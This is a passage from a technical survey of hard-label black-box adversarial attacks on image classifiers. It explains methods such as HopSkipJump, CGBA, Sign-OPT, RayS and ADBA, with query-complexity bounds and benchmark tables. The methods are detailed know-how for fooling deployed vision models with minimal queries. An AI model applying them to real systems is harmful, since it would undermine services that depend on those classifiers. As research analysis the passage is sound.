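The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the type of classifier. When the training points lie on two parallel line segments, attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, takes a number of queries at least proportional to the size of the training set. The classifier's boundary is a jagged line that depends on every training point, so a query in one place reveals almost nothing about the rest. If a linear classifier were trained on the same data, the attacker could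 find its boundary with two binary searches, because two points determine a line.

Głuch and Urbanke studied a small network with quadratic activations that classifies points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. They argue that an attack needs at least on the order of d queries, and suggest that about d² might be enough because an ellipsoid has about d² parameters. They proved the lower bound only for simpler, cap-shaped error regions, and conjectured that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

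Another of their theorems ties the limit to accuracy, but the bound is weak for ordinary image classifiers. Even with the theorem's constant set to 1 and an attacker who could fool the model on every input, it guarantees only a minimum of fewer than three queries for a classifier that errs on 5% of inputs. The bound also isn't directly comparable with benchmark results, because Głuch and Urbanke count the queries needed to learn a rule for all images, whereas benchmark attacks query the model afresh for each image.

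### What optimisation theory adds

Optimisation theory gives sharper limits but needs stronger assumptions. It usually assumes that the function is convex, so every local minimum is global, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. The quantity A = LR²/ε summarises the difficulty of a problem, where R is the distance from the starting point to a minimum and ε here is the allowed error in the function value.

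The best gradient methods need on the order of √A steps. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* that methods using only exact function values need at least on the order of d·min(d, √A) evaluations, even if they choose each one adaptively and at random. For moderate accuracy, where A lies between 32 and d², known methods match this bound, so getting a single number instead of a gradient multiplies the number of queries needed by about d. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) addresses the same increase for convex functions with a limited slope, where earlier lower bounds for randomised methods did not include the factor d.

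Going from function values to one-bit comparisons increases the number of queries much less. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) gives a method that uses only comparisons of which of two points has the lower value. It needs on the order of d√A comparisons, which matches methods with exact values up to logarithmic factors. No comparison method can do substantially better for A between 32 and d², because two function values are enough to answer a comparison, so the lower bound for methods with function values also applies to comparison methods.

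Their method estimates the gradient's direction in three stages, adapted from earlier work. It finds the sign of every component, runs a tournament to pick one of the largest, and uses bisection to measure the ratio of every other component to that one. This recovers the sizes that a plain sign estimate loses, so the cosine can exceed the ceiling of 0.80. In d = 150,528 dimensions, guaranteeing a cosine of 0.9 would take about 2.26 million comparisons by their formula, more than twelve times the counting limit.

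Xu and colleagues assume that the ray distance is convex and smooth when they derive their convergence rates. For image classifiers, it is neither convex nor smooth everywhere, because it is infinite in directions that never reach a wrong label and can jump where the boundary folds. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives lower bounds for functions that need not be convex. These bounds still grow in proportion to d, but they apply only to finding a point where the function is nearly flat, which may be far from the smallest perturbation.

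A label also gives the attacker less than a direct comparison of any two directions would. The attacker can compare a new direction with the current one in a single query, because the distance to the decision boundary along the current direction is already known. To compare two new directions, the attacker must first search for the boundary along one of them.

Numerical precision is another obstacle. Richtárik and Mahran assume exact arithmetic, and at A = 100 one of their searches has to be accurate to about 5 × 10⁻²³ of LR², far finer than ordinary floating-point numbers can resolve. Ma and colleagues had a milder version of this problem and switched off a fast, low-precision mode on their graphics processors because its errors were large, especially in attacks on vision transformers. Random noise in the classifier would be worse still. Richtárik and Mahran can handle wrong answers by majority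 vote if every answer is correct with a fixed probability above one half, but a classifier that adds noise to its input doesn't meet this condition, because its answers are almost random near the boundary.

The assumptions can also make attacks look harder than they are. Another part of Dorn and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound of 5d/16 evaluations, which is 47,040 for a 224×224 color image. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries on ResNet-50. The bound applies to finding a point close to the minimum of the hardest function in the theorem's class, whereas an attack needs only one misclassified point within the perturbation budget.

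## Hard-label attacks that follow the decision boundary

The Boundary Attack was the first hard-label attack that worked on ImageNet networks. It takes random steps along the decision boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original. Later attacks also follow the boundary but need far fewer queries. Some use the labels to estimate the boundary's normal (the direction perpendicular to it, which is also the gradient's direction there). Others skip this estimate by making a stronger assumption about the boundary's shape.

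### A random walk along the boundary

Let D be the distance from the original image to the current misclassified one. Each step of the attack by Brendel and colleagues has two parts:

1. Add Gaussian noise of length δD, then pull the result back to distance D from the original. The image has now moved sideways on a sphere around the original. Query it.
2. If the classifier still gets the image wrong, move it towards the original by εD and query again.

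The attack keeps the result if it is still misclassified and otherwise goes back to the previous image. It also adjusts both step sizes, δ and ε. Where the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of δD, about half of the sideways moves should leave the image misclassified. The attack reduces δ if the share is much lower and increases it if the share is near half or above. It reduces ε when few inward moves succeed and increases it when many do. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

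A calculation for a flat boundary shows why this takes so many queries. Let α be the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the original image to the current one. The smallest possible distortion is then D cos α, and α falls to zero as the attack approaches it. In d dimensions a random sideways step is almost perpendicular to the normal, so it moves the image into the adversarial region by only about gδD sin α/√d, where g is a standard normal random number. Pulling the image back to the sphere and moving it inward use up D cos α (δ²/2 + ε). A step therefore succeeds if

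$$\varepsilon + \frac{\delta^2}{2} \le \delta \tan\alpha\,\frac{g}{\sqrt d}.$$

With the best choice of δ and ε, about 12% of steps succeed, and the average step shortens D by a fraction of about 0.083 tan²α/d. On a 224-pixel ImageNet image, a run that starts far away needs about 37,000 steps to get within five times the smallest distortion, 261,000 to get within twice, and 1.6 million to get within 10%. Brendel and colleagues' count of 1.2 million queries on ResNet-50 is consistent with these figures. The attack uses rejected steps only to adjust δ and ε.

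It can also settle in different places. Ten runs on one image ended at two distinct adversarial examples with similar distances.

The Evolutionary Attack of 2019 keeps the random steps but draws them in a smaller space and adapts their covariance, so that it makes larger changes where these have worked before. It is a simple form of CMA-ES, a general evolutionary optimiser, and compares one new candidate at a time with the current image. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) reports that this form took about four times as long to run on ImageNet as CGBA, a later attack described below, although running time doesn't show how many queries each attack used.

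### HopSkipJump

Chen and colleagues use the labels that the Boundary Attack throws away. Their attack, HopSkipJump, starts each iteration t from a misclassified image at distance D from the original. For the ℓ2 norm, the three stages are:

1. **Boundary search.** Run a binary search on the straight line to the original until the interval is shorter than $D/d^{3/2}$, and keep the misclassified end, $x_t$.
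2. **Direction estimate.** Draw B random vectors $u_b$ of length 1, query each $x_t + \delta u_b$ with δ = D/d, and set $\varphi_b$ to +1 if the image is misclassified and to −1 otherwise. The estimate is
$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\varphi_b-\bar\varphi)\,u_b, \qquad \bar\varphi = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi_b,$$
rescaled to length 1.
3. **Step-size search.** Try a step of length D/√t along $\hat v$, and halve it until the new image is misclassified. The next iteration starts there.

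The average $\bar\varphi$ is the baseline correction, which matters because the boundary search stops slightly inside the adversarial region. In the formulation given by *PopSkipJump* (2021), a version for classifiers that give random answers, the probe length is √d times the search interval. A probe therefore typically moves towards or away from the boundary by about the largest error the search can leave. On a flat boundary, between 50% and 84% of probes are then misclassified. If 70 out of 100 are, then without the correction the surplus of positive answers adds random vectors that carry no information about the boundary. The average $\bar\varphi$ is 0.4 in this case, so the correction gives each positive answer a weight of 0.6 and each negative one a weight of −1.4, and the weights sum to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the variance once the average answer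 is further from zero than roughly 1/√B, or 0.1 for 100 probes.

The number of probes at iteration t is 100√t, so later estimates are less noisy. Chen and colleagues also prove that the attack converges to a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, if it has the exact gradient and takes steps of length $D\,t^{-q}$ with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The attack uses q = 1/2, which the proof does not cover, and the point of convergence may be only a local minimum.

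For a 224-pixel image at distance 40, the boundary search needs 26 queries to narrow the interval to 0.0000007. The attack then sends 100 probes of length 0.00027. If steps of 40 and 20 fail and 10 works, the step-size search takes three queries, and the iteration uses 129 in total. The next table assumes three step-size trials in every iteration.

| Iteration | Boundary search | Probes | Step trials | Queries in this iteration | Queries so far |
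|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 100 | 3 | 129 | 129 |
| 5 | 26 | 223 | 3 | 252 | about 980 |
| 16 | 26 | 400 | 3 | 429 | about 4,900 |
| 42 | 26 | 648 | 3 | 677 | about 19,700 |

With 1,000 queries, the attack can change direction only five times. About 85% of those queries are probes, and the share rises to 94% by 20,000 queries.

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on correctly classified images, 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The table gives the median ℓ2 distortion.

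| Network and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
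| CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

In all four settings, HopSkipJump had a smaller distortion after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack had after 20,000, so it needed at most a quarter as many queries to match it. The flat-boundary calculation gives a similar factor of 3.8. While the image is still several times further away than it needs to be, an iteration with an ideal step length shortens D by a fraction of about γ² tan²α/2, where γ is the cosine between the estimated and true normals. Since γ² is about 2B/(πd) for B probes, each probe contributes 0.32 tan²α/d, which is 3.8 times as much as a step of the Boundary Attack. Both formulas have d in the denominator, so HopSkipJump saves only a constant factor, and the number of queries it needs still grows with the dimension.

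HopSkipJump's median distortion varies between experiments. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) reran the attack against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 random ImageNet images. The untargeted medians were 13.42, 3.76 and 1.79 at the same three budgets, up to twice those of Chen and colleagues, while the targeted medians were lower. Chen and colleagues took their 100 ImageNet images from only ten classes. A new attack's distortion should therefore not be compared with a HopSkipJump figure copied from another paper.

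### Sampling in a subspace

*QEBA* (2020) changes only the direction estimate. It draws each random vector from an n-dimensional space, multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a full-size image pattern, and averages the labels as before. The matrix can enlarge low-resolution patterns, produce low-frequency waves, or combine the principal components of a collection of gradients.

The method assumes that the boundary's normal lies largely in the subspace. Reza and colleagues varied the number of low-frequency dimensions in untargeted CGBA attacks on 100 images:

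| Dimensions searched | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 10.49 | 2.07 | 1.19 |
| 37,632 | 7.02 | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| 9,408 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| 2,352 | 4.72 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| about 1,000 | 4.81 | 1.65 | 1.41 |

The smallest subspace is among the best at 1,000 queries but the worst at 10,000, presumably because it leaves out part of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The best choice of subspace therefore depends on the attacker's query budget.

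### Treating the boundary as flat

If the decision boundary were flat, the point on it nearest the original image would lie along the boundary's normal from that image. GeoDA, an untargeted attack, estimates the normal at a boundary point and then searches for the boundary from the original image in that direction. It also calculates how to divide a given query budget among its iterations.

GeoDA's weakness is that it depends on an accurate estimate of the boundary normal. If the cosine between the estimated and true normals is γ, the search reaches a flat boundary at 1/γ times the smallest possible distortion, so a cosine of 0.1 gives a perturbation ten times larger than necessary. HopSkipJump tolerates poor estimates because it combines each one with the progress it has already made, but GeoDA needs large batches and a small subspace to compensate for them. In tests by Reza and colleagues,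 GeoDA did better than HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries but worse by 10,000. On a sharply curved boundary, the search along the normal may miss the adversarial region.

SurFree searches for closer adversarial images without estimating a gradient. It picks a random plane through the original image and the current adversarial image, then runs a binary search along the semicircle whose diameter joins them. If the decision boundary is flat, this search finds the boundary point in that plane nearest the original image. That point lies on the semicircle because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle.

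Whether this saves queries depends on how many it takes to search a plane. On a flat boundary, moving to the best point in a random plane shortens D by a fraction of tan²α/(2d) on average, so one plane is worth about 1.57 HopSkipJump probes. Finding that point takes at least one query to learn which side to search and several more to locate the angle. Probing for the normal therefore uses queries more efficiently once the batch is large enough that its own search adds few queries per probe. Reza and colleagues reached the same conclusion by experiment.

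*Triangle Attack* (2021) also picks a random plane through the original image, but it does not look for the boundary in it. It builds a triangle from the original image, the current adversarial image and a new point, and queries the new point. It keeps one angle of the triangle as a learned value and searches over another until the new point is misclassified. The distance then follows from the law of sines, as Xu and colleagues note. If the angle at the current image is a and the angle at the original is b, the new distance is

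$$D' = D\,\frac{\sin a}{\sin(a+b)}.$$

For example, D' is 0.88D when a = 60° and b = 20°. When a + b = 90°, the new point lies on SurFree's semicircle.

The attack doesn't need a flat boundary, only an adversarial region wide enough to contain the new point. This works well early on, when the image is deep inside the region. Close to the minimum distortion, few triangles give an adversarial point, and the attack samples only low-frequency directions. In the ResNet-50 tests by Reza and colleagues, its median distortion fell only from 6.26 at 1,000 queries to 4.73 at 20,000.

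### Searching along a curve

HopSkipJump accepts the first step length that leaves the image misclassified. If the boundary is flat and the estimated direction points even slightly into the adversarial region, every length passes this test, so the attack accepts the first one it tries, D/√t, even if it is a poor choice. When γ is 0.02, nearly all of the step is noise parallel to the boundary.

The Tangent Attack chooses the end point geometrically. It places a hemisphere around the boundary point on the adversarial side and draws a tangent line to it from the original image, in the plane that contains the original, the boundary point and the estimated normal. If the boundary is flat, moving back to it from the tangent point gives the shortest perturbation possible from any point on the hemisphere. This choice needs no extra queries. A variant for curved boundaries replaces the hemisphere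 with half an ellipsoid. The saving over HopSkipJump was small in the ResNet-50 tests by Reza and colleagues. After 5,000 queries, the Tangent Attack's median distortion was 3.77 against HopSkipJump's 3.76 in untargeted attacks, and 31.94 against 34.58 in targeted ones.

CGBA estimates the boundary's normal from 30√t probes at iteration t, then uses a few more queries to find the best point on SurFree's semicircle in the plane that contains the estimate. A point on the semicircle at angle ψ from the current direction has distortion D cos ψ, where D is the current distortion. The attack tries 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on until the classifier labels the image correctly, then narrows the angle by binary search. If D is 10 and the search ends at 30°, the new distortion is 8.66. No point on the semicircle is further from the original than the current image, so an iteration cannot increase the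 distortion.

CGBA needs its estimate of the normal only to pick a good plane, so errors within the plane, which can be large, do little harm. On a CIFAR-10 network, *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) found that estimated normals were off within the plane by 38° when the attack started with 40 probes and by 48° when it started with 10.

Reza and colleagues tested CGBA on four ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and a vision transformer) and two CIFAR-10 networks, with up to 20,000 queries. They used 1,000 images for untargeted attacks and 1,000 pairs for targeted ones. These are the median ℓ2 distortions on ResNet-50:

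| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 2.49 | 1.79 |
| | CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| | CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Targeted | HopSkipJump | 64.27 | 34.58 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| | CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| | CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

On VGG-16, CGBA reached 0.50 in untargeted attacks after 20,000 queries, and CGBA-H, its variant for curved boundaries, reached 3.67 in targeted ones.

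The semicircle explains only part of CGBA's lead over HopSkipJump. CGBA drew its probes from 9,408 low-frequency dimensions, while HopSkipJump apparently searched all 150,528. In the test of subspace sizes, CGBA with 84,672 dimensions reached 10.49 after 1,000 queries, so most of its early lead comes from the subspace. After 10,000 queries, CGBA with 84,672 dimensions reached 1.19, about half of HopSkipJump's 2.49, and the smaller subspace lowered this only to 0.88. The comparison is rough because the subspace test used 100 images and the main test used 1,000.

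### Curved boundaries in targeted attacks

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can move the image into any of 999 wrong classes, but a targeted attack has to keep it inside the target class. Reza and colleagues traced the decision boundary in a few planes and found that it was nearly flat for untargeted attacks, while for targeted attacks the adversarial region was narrow and its boundary sharply curved.

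Sun measured the curvature by fitting a circle to the boundary between successive points of a CGBA attack, on 50 pairs of images. The measure uses the current distortion as its unit of length, so a radius of 1 means that the boundary bends as sharply as a circle whose radius equals the distortion. Converting Sun's average logarithms back into radii gives:

| ℓ2 distortion, ImageNet | Radius, untargeted | Radius, targeted |
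|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1.95 | 0.11 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| 30 to 40 | 2.44 | 0.04 |

Targeted attacks start at large distortions, where the boundary can be treated as flat only for moves of up to a few percent of the distance. CGBA's semicircular search path therefore leaves the adversarial region almost at once, and a search that ends at an angle of 5° reduces the distortion by only 0.4%. This is why CGBA did worse than HopSkipJump in targeted attacks with 1,000 queries. It had overtaken HopSkipJump by 10,000 queries, when the adversarial image was closer to the original and the boundary was less curved.

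CGBA-H starts from the angle between the current direction and the estimated normal, and halves that angle until the point on the semicircle is misclassified. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the original image. Because it can leave the semicircle, it can follow a narrow misclassified region toward the original image.

Sun's attack uses the fitted circles to choose a path between the semicircle and the straight line. After 1,000 queries, its mean distortion in targeted attacks on ResNet-50 was 62.78, compared with 63.91 for CGBA-H. With only 100 image pairs, this 2% gap is too small to show that the curvature estimate helps.

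The starting image matters much more at this budget. Reza and colleagues found that a line search towards one random picture of the target class gave a distortion of about 85 after 20 queries. Trying 50 pictures and keeping the best direction took about 110 more queries and lowered the distortion by over 30, to roughly the level CGBA-H reached after 1,000 queries from a single random picture. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) presents an attack that uses the edges in the target picture to decide how to move it towards the original while keeping the target label. It reports nearly 70% fewer queries than earlier attacks at low budgets, and the resulting image can serve as the starting point for an attack such as CGBA-H.

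### Mixing the current direction with the normal

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo et al., ICML 2025) searches over mixtures of the current perturbation direction and the estimated normal, with a weight k on the normal. As k grows from zero, the distance to the boundary typically falls and then rises again. TtBA uses a binary search, at one query per step, to find the weight $k_{\text{bridge}}$ at which the distance returns to its value at k = 0. It then uses two thirds of $k_{\text{bridge}}$ as the new weight, which Wang and colleagues observed to be close to the best choice.

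The two-thirds rule fits a curved boundary better than a flat one. On a flat boundary, the distance is symmetric around its minimum, so the best angle is half the bridge angle, and for small angles the best weight is about half of $k_{\text{bridge}}$. A best weight of two thirds of $k_{\text{bridge}}$ suggests that the distance rises more steeply after the minimum than it fell before it, as it would where the mixed direction runs into the edge of a narrow region. However, the rule was only observed on the networks tested and may not hold on a boundary with a different shape.

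All the methods in this section can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every nearby direction is worse and no mixture shortens the perturbation, even with a good estimate of the normal. Chen and colleagues suspected that this happens in targeted HopSkipJump attacks that start from an arbitrary picture. TtBA tests for these local optima and has a way to escape them. Wang and colleagues evaluated TtBA on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it outperformed earlier untargeted and targeted attacks on most of the datasets and networks.

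## Hard-label attacks that search over directions

The attacks in the previous section move an image step by step along the decision boundary. Another family stores only a direction away from the original image and tries to turn that direction towards the nearest point where the label changes. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) started this line of work with the attack now known as OPT.

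### From labels to distances

The ray distance g(θ) is the distance from the original image x to the first adversarial point in the direction θ:

$$g(\theta) = \inf\Bigl\{\lambda > 0 : \Phi\Bigl(x + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Bigr) = 1\Bigr\}.$$

OPT looks for the direction θ with the smallest ray distance g(θ). (Some papers write f(θ), but f is the classifier here.) The indicator Φ is a step function, but for most directions a small turn changes g(θ) only slightly, even when the classifier has no gradient. Cheng and colleagues attacked a model built from decision trees on MNIST and reached an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.55 in about 32,000 queries.

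Computing each value of g requires a boundary search. For the first direction, OPT moves outward in equal steps until the label changes, then bisects the last step. Later searches start from the most recent distance and widen the interval by 1% at a time until it contains the boundary. If that distance is 10, the new one differs by less than 1%, and the tolerance is 0.0001, a search takes two queries to bracket the boundary and ten to bisect the resulting interval of 0.1, or 12 in total.

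OPT estimates the gradient of g from finite differences along random vectors u:

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta+\beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u.$$

Estimating the slope along one vector takes two boundary searches. OPT averages over 20 vectors that share the value g(θ), so each estimate takes 21 searches, or about 250 queries. Less exact searches would use fewer queries but would not work well, because OPT sets β to 0.005 and dividing by β multiplies any error by 200. A tolerance of 0.0001 can put the slope off by 0.02. OPT then runs more searches to choose the step size.

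On ImageNet, OPT did modestly better than the Boundary Attack. On 100 images with ResNet-50, it reached an average distortion of 4.71 after 127,086 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after 123,407. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack did slightly better.

One way to save queries is to measure fewer directions. *BO-DBA* (Zhang and Yu, 2023) minimises the same distance with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the distances measured so far and uses it to choose the next direction. The attack searches fewer than a hundred dimensions, which probably excludes the best directions. The paper reports that it converges within 200 queries to a distortion that HopSkipJump and OPT need over 15,000 queries to reach. At 12 queries per measurement, 200 queries cover only about 16 directions.

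### One query per direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, kept the objective but stopped measuring the distance along every sampled direction. Their attack only asks whether the new direction is better, which takes one query at the old distance:

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl(g(\theta+\beta u) - g(\theta)\bigr) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \Phi\Bigl(x + g(\theta)\,\dfrac{\theta+\beta u}{\|\theta+\beta u\|}\Bigr) = 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

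Suppose the boundary lies at distance 10 along θ. The attack turns slightly towards u and queries the image at distance 10 in the new direction. The answer is −1 if the classifier still misclassifies that image, and +1 otherwise. An answer of −1 is always correct in showing that the boundary in the new direction is no further than 10, because g is the smallest distance at which the label is adversarial. An answer of +1 can be wrong if the ray enters and leaves a thin adversarial region before distance 10.

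Sign-OPT multiplies each u by its sign, averages the results over 200 random vectors and moves θ against the average. The formulas for expected squared cosines from the section on single labels give the saving on the gradient estimate itself:

| One gradient estimate | OPT, 20 directions | Sign-OPT, 200 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, at 12 per boundary search | 252 | 200 |
| Expected squared cosine with the gradient, times d | 20 | 128 |
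| Queries per unit of squared cosine | 12.6 | 1.6 |

By this calculation, Sign-OPT makes about eight times as much guaranteed progress per query as OPT. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' measurements, in which Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries. On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reached an average distortion of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, while after 160,000 queries OPT had reached 4.27 and the Boundary Attack 4.62.

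The Sign-OPT paper's comparison with a gradient attack is less reliable. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT reached 0.13 after 12,000 queries, about half the 0.25 the paper reports for C&W, Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack. The earlier OPT paper used the same network design but found 0.10 for C&W, after tuning the attack's main parameter separately for each image. Both papers tested 100 random images, so the samples differ, but the gap between the two C&W results is large enough to suggest that the later C&W runs were weak.

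Cheng and colleagues also tried to get more information from the signs with a variant called SVM-OPT, which looks for the shortest vector z whose dot product with each $u_q$ has the observed sign and a size of at least 1. It performed almost exactly like Sign-OPT because 200 random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and for perpendicular vectors of equal length, the shortest such z points in the same direction as the signed sum that Sign-OPT uses.

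Their convergence theorem offers little reassurance at realistic settings. After T iterations with Q vectors each, the expected size of the gradient is

$$O\Bigl(\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt T} + \frac{d}{\sqrt Q}\Bigr).$$

The second term does not shrink as the attack runs longer. For a 224×224 image and Q = 200, it is about 10,600 before constants. The experiments are much better evidence that the attack works than the theorem is.

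### Flipping blocks of signs

OPT and Sign-OPT were designed for the ℓ2 norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops the gradient estimate and searches only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. These point to the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where score-based attacks such as Square Attack also search. All sign directions have the same length, so the one with the shortest ray distance also has the smallest ℓ∞ distortion.

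RayS starts with every entry at +1, which brightens the whole image, and measures the distance to the boundary. It then works in stages:

1. Cut the list of d entries into $2^s$ blocks of consecutive values, starting with s = 0.
2. Flip all the signs in one block and query the image at the current best distance.
3. If the label is correct, discard the flip. If it is wrong, run a binary search for the new, shorter distance and keep the flip.
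4. After the last block, raise s by one, which halves the block size.

Step 2 is the same one-query test as in Sign-OPT, but RayS uses the result to accept or reject a flip. A rejected flip takes one query, and an accepted flip takes about ten more. The attack has no step size or other setting to tune.

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, RayS ends at a direction that no single sign flip can improve. Getting there would take at least one pass over all 150,528 signs of a 224-pixel image. With 10,000 queries, RayS could complete stages only up to the one with 4,096 blocks of about 37 values each, even if every flip failed its test. It still works at ordinary query budgets because neighbouring pixels tend to have gradients of the same sign, so coarse blocks are enough.

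The table shows their untargeted results on 1,000 ImageNet images. The last column counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 0.05, at most 10,000 queries | ASR | AQN, successes only | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 1,345 | about 8,770 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 750 | about 8,160 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 3,104 | about 7,520 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 574 | about 590 |

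Averages over only the successful attacks are misleading here too. Chen and Gu point out that OPT's average is lower than Sign-OPT's only because OPT fails on more images. They also note that Sign-OPT is an ℓ2 method, so its poor performance here does not contradict its original results. RayS handles only untargeted attacks.

### Comparing two directions at a guessed distance

RayS still runs a full binary search whenever a flip passes the test. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) avoids this by comparing two flips directly. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately, giving directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and queries both at the current best distance. If neither changes the label, it moves on after two queries. If both do, it lowers the test distance and queries both again, raising or lowering the distance until exactly one of the two images fools the classifier.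 It keeps that direction and takes the test distance as the new best distance, although the true boundary may be closer.

The count of four queries per comparison comes from a probability argument. Let a be the chance that a direction's ray distance is below the test distance. If the two directions' ray distances are independent, exactly one is below the test distance with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is largest at a = 1/2, where it equals one half, so the attack then needs two attempts on average, each with two queries.

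ADBA's basic version tests two directions at the midpoint of the remaining interval, while the refined version, ADBA-md, tests them at the estimated median distance. The curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to measured distances rises towards the current best distance, and its median is at about 73% of that distance. Only 23% of directions would have distances below the midpoint, so a test there would have a 35% chance of separating the two directions, compared with 50% at the median.

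On six ImageNet networks, ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per iteration, and the midpoint version averaged 4.3 to 4.8. ADBA-md's averages are close to the predicted four but don't confirm it, because they include comparisons that end after two queries when neither flip helps. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since $d_1$ and $d_2$ agree on all but two blocks. Neither point affects the comparison with RayS, in which ADBA-md used 35% to 58% fewer queries on average with similar or slightly higher success rates.

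Because ADBA records only approximate distances, it can switch to a worse direction. Suppose the recorded best distance is 0.10, but the boundary along the current direction is really at 0.06. If $d_1$ reaches the boundary at 0.09 and $d_2$ at 0.12, ADBA switches to $d_1$, even though the current direction is better. Wang and colleagues tried checking for this, but the check doubled the number of queries for little benefit. ADBA-md uses fewer queries per comparison than the midpoint version, but each comparison makes less progress, so it needed 1% to 18% more iterations. It still used 6% to 20% fewer queries in total.

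RayS averaged 1,244 queries on ResNet-50 in tests by Wang and colleagues, more than twice the 574 in its original paper. The perturbation budgets and query limit were the same, but they used newer weights. Two sets of weights for the same architecture can therefore produce a larger difference in query counts than two different attacks do.

### Adding momentum

Sign-OPT uses each gradient estimate once and discards it. ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, keeps a running memory of past estimates and applies Nesterov's acceleration, a standard method for speeding up gradient descent. It tracks the current direction θ and a momentum vector m, which starts equal to θ. Each iteration has four steps:

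1. Mix the two into a look-ahead direction $\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\theta + \alpha m$, and measure the distance along it.
2. Collect q one-query signs around $\tilde\theta$ and combine them into a vector v of length 1.
3. Run one more boundary search, slightly towards v, to find the slope of g along v. This gives the first gradient estimate, $\hat g_1 = (\nabla g^\top v)\,v$.
4. Scale it up to get the second, and update both vectors:

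$$\hat g_2 = \frac{d}{\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1}\,\hat g_1, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \frac{1}{\hat L}\,\hat g_1, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\,\hat g_2.$$

Here $\hat L$ is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes, and ζ is a small constant set by the theory. The two estimates point the same way, but with q = 200 and a 224×224 image, $\hat g_2$ is about 1,180 times longer. The first estimate is the part of the gradient that the queries found, which is tiny on average, and it is safe to step along. The second equals the true gradient on average, so its errors tend to cancel as m adds up many estimates. Both come from the same queries. An iteration takes about 234 queries, with 200 for signs and 17 for each of two boundary searches.

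Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the current ray distance and the best possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² over T iterations. For Sign-OPT, they prove a rate of ln T/T. Doubling the iterations therefore cuts the first bound to a quarter and the second to a little more than half. The faster rate holds for an idealised version of the algorithm if g is smooth and convex. The version they ran replaces slopes with finite differences and clips long gradient estimates.

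The 1/T² rate leaves out a constant that depends on c, the expected squared cosine between one gradient estimate and the true gradient. For q = 200 and d = 150,528, c is about 0.00085. Under its own assumptions, the theorem guarantees at most a reduction of the gap by a factor of 1 + (cT)²/4. After 10,000 queries, or about 43 iterations, that is an improvement of 0.03%. Guaranteeing that the gap halves would take about 2,360 iterations, or more than half a million queries. Searching a 9,408-dimensional subspace that contained the whole gradient would reduce this to about 34,000 queries.

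Convexity is a bigger problem than the jumps and infinite distances mentioned earlier, because a ray distance that varies at all cannot be convex. The function g depends only on a direction, so stretching θ does not change it. For any two directions a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

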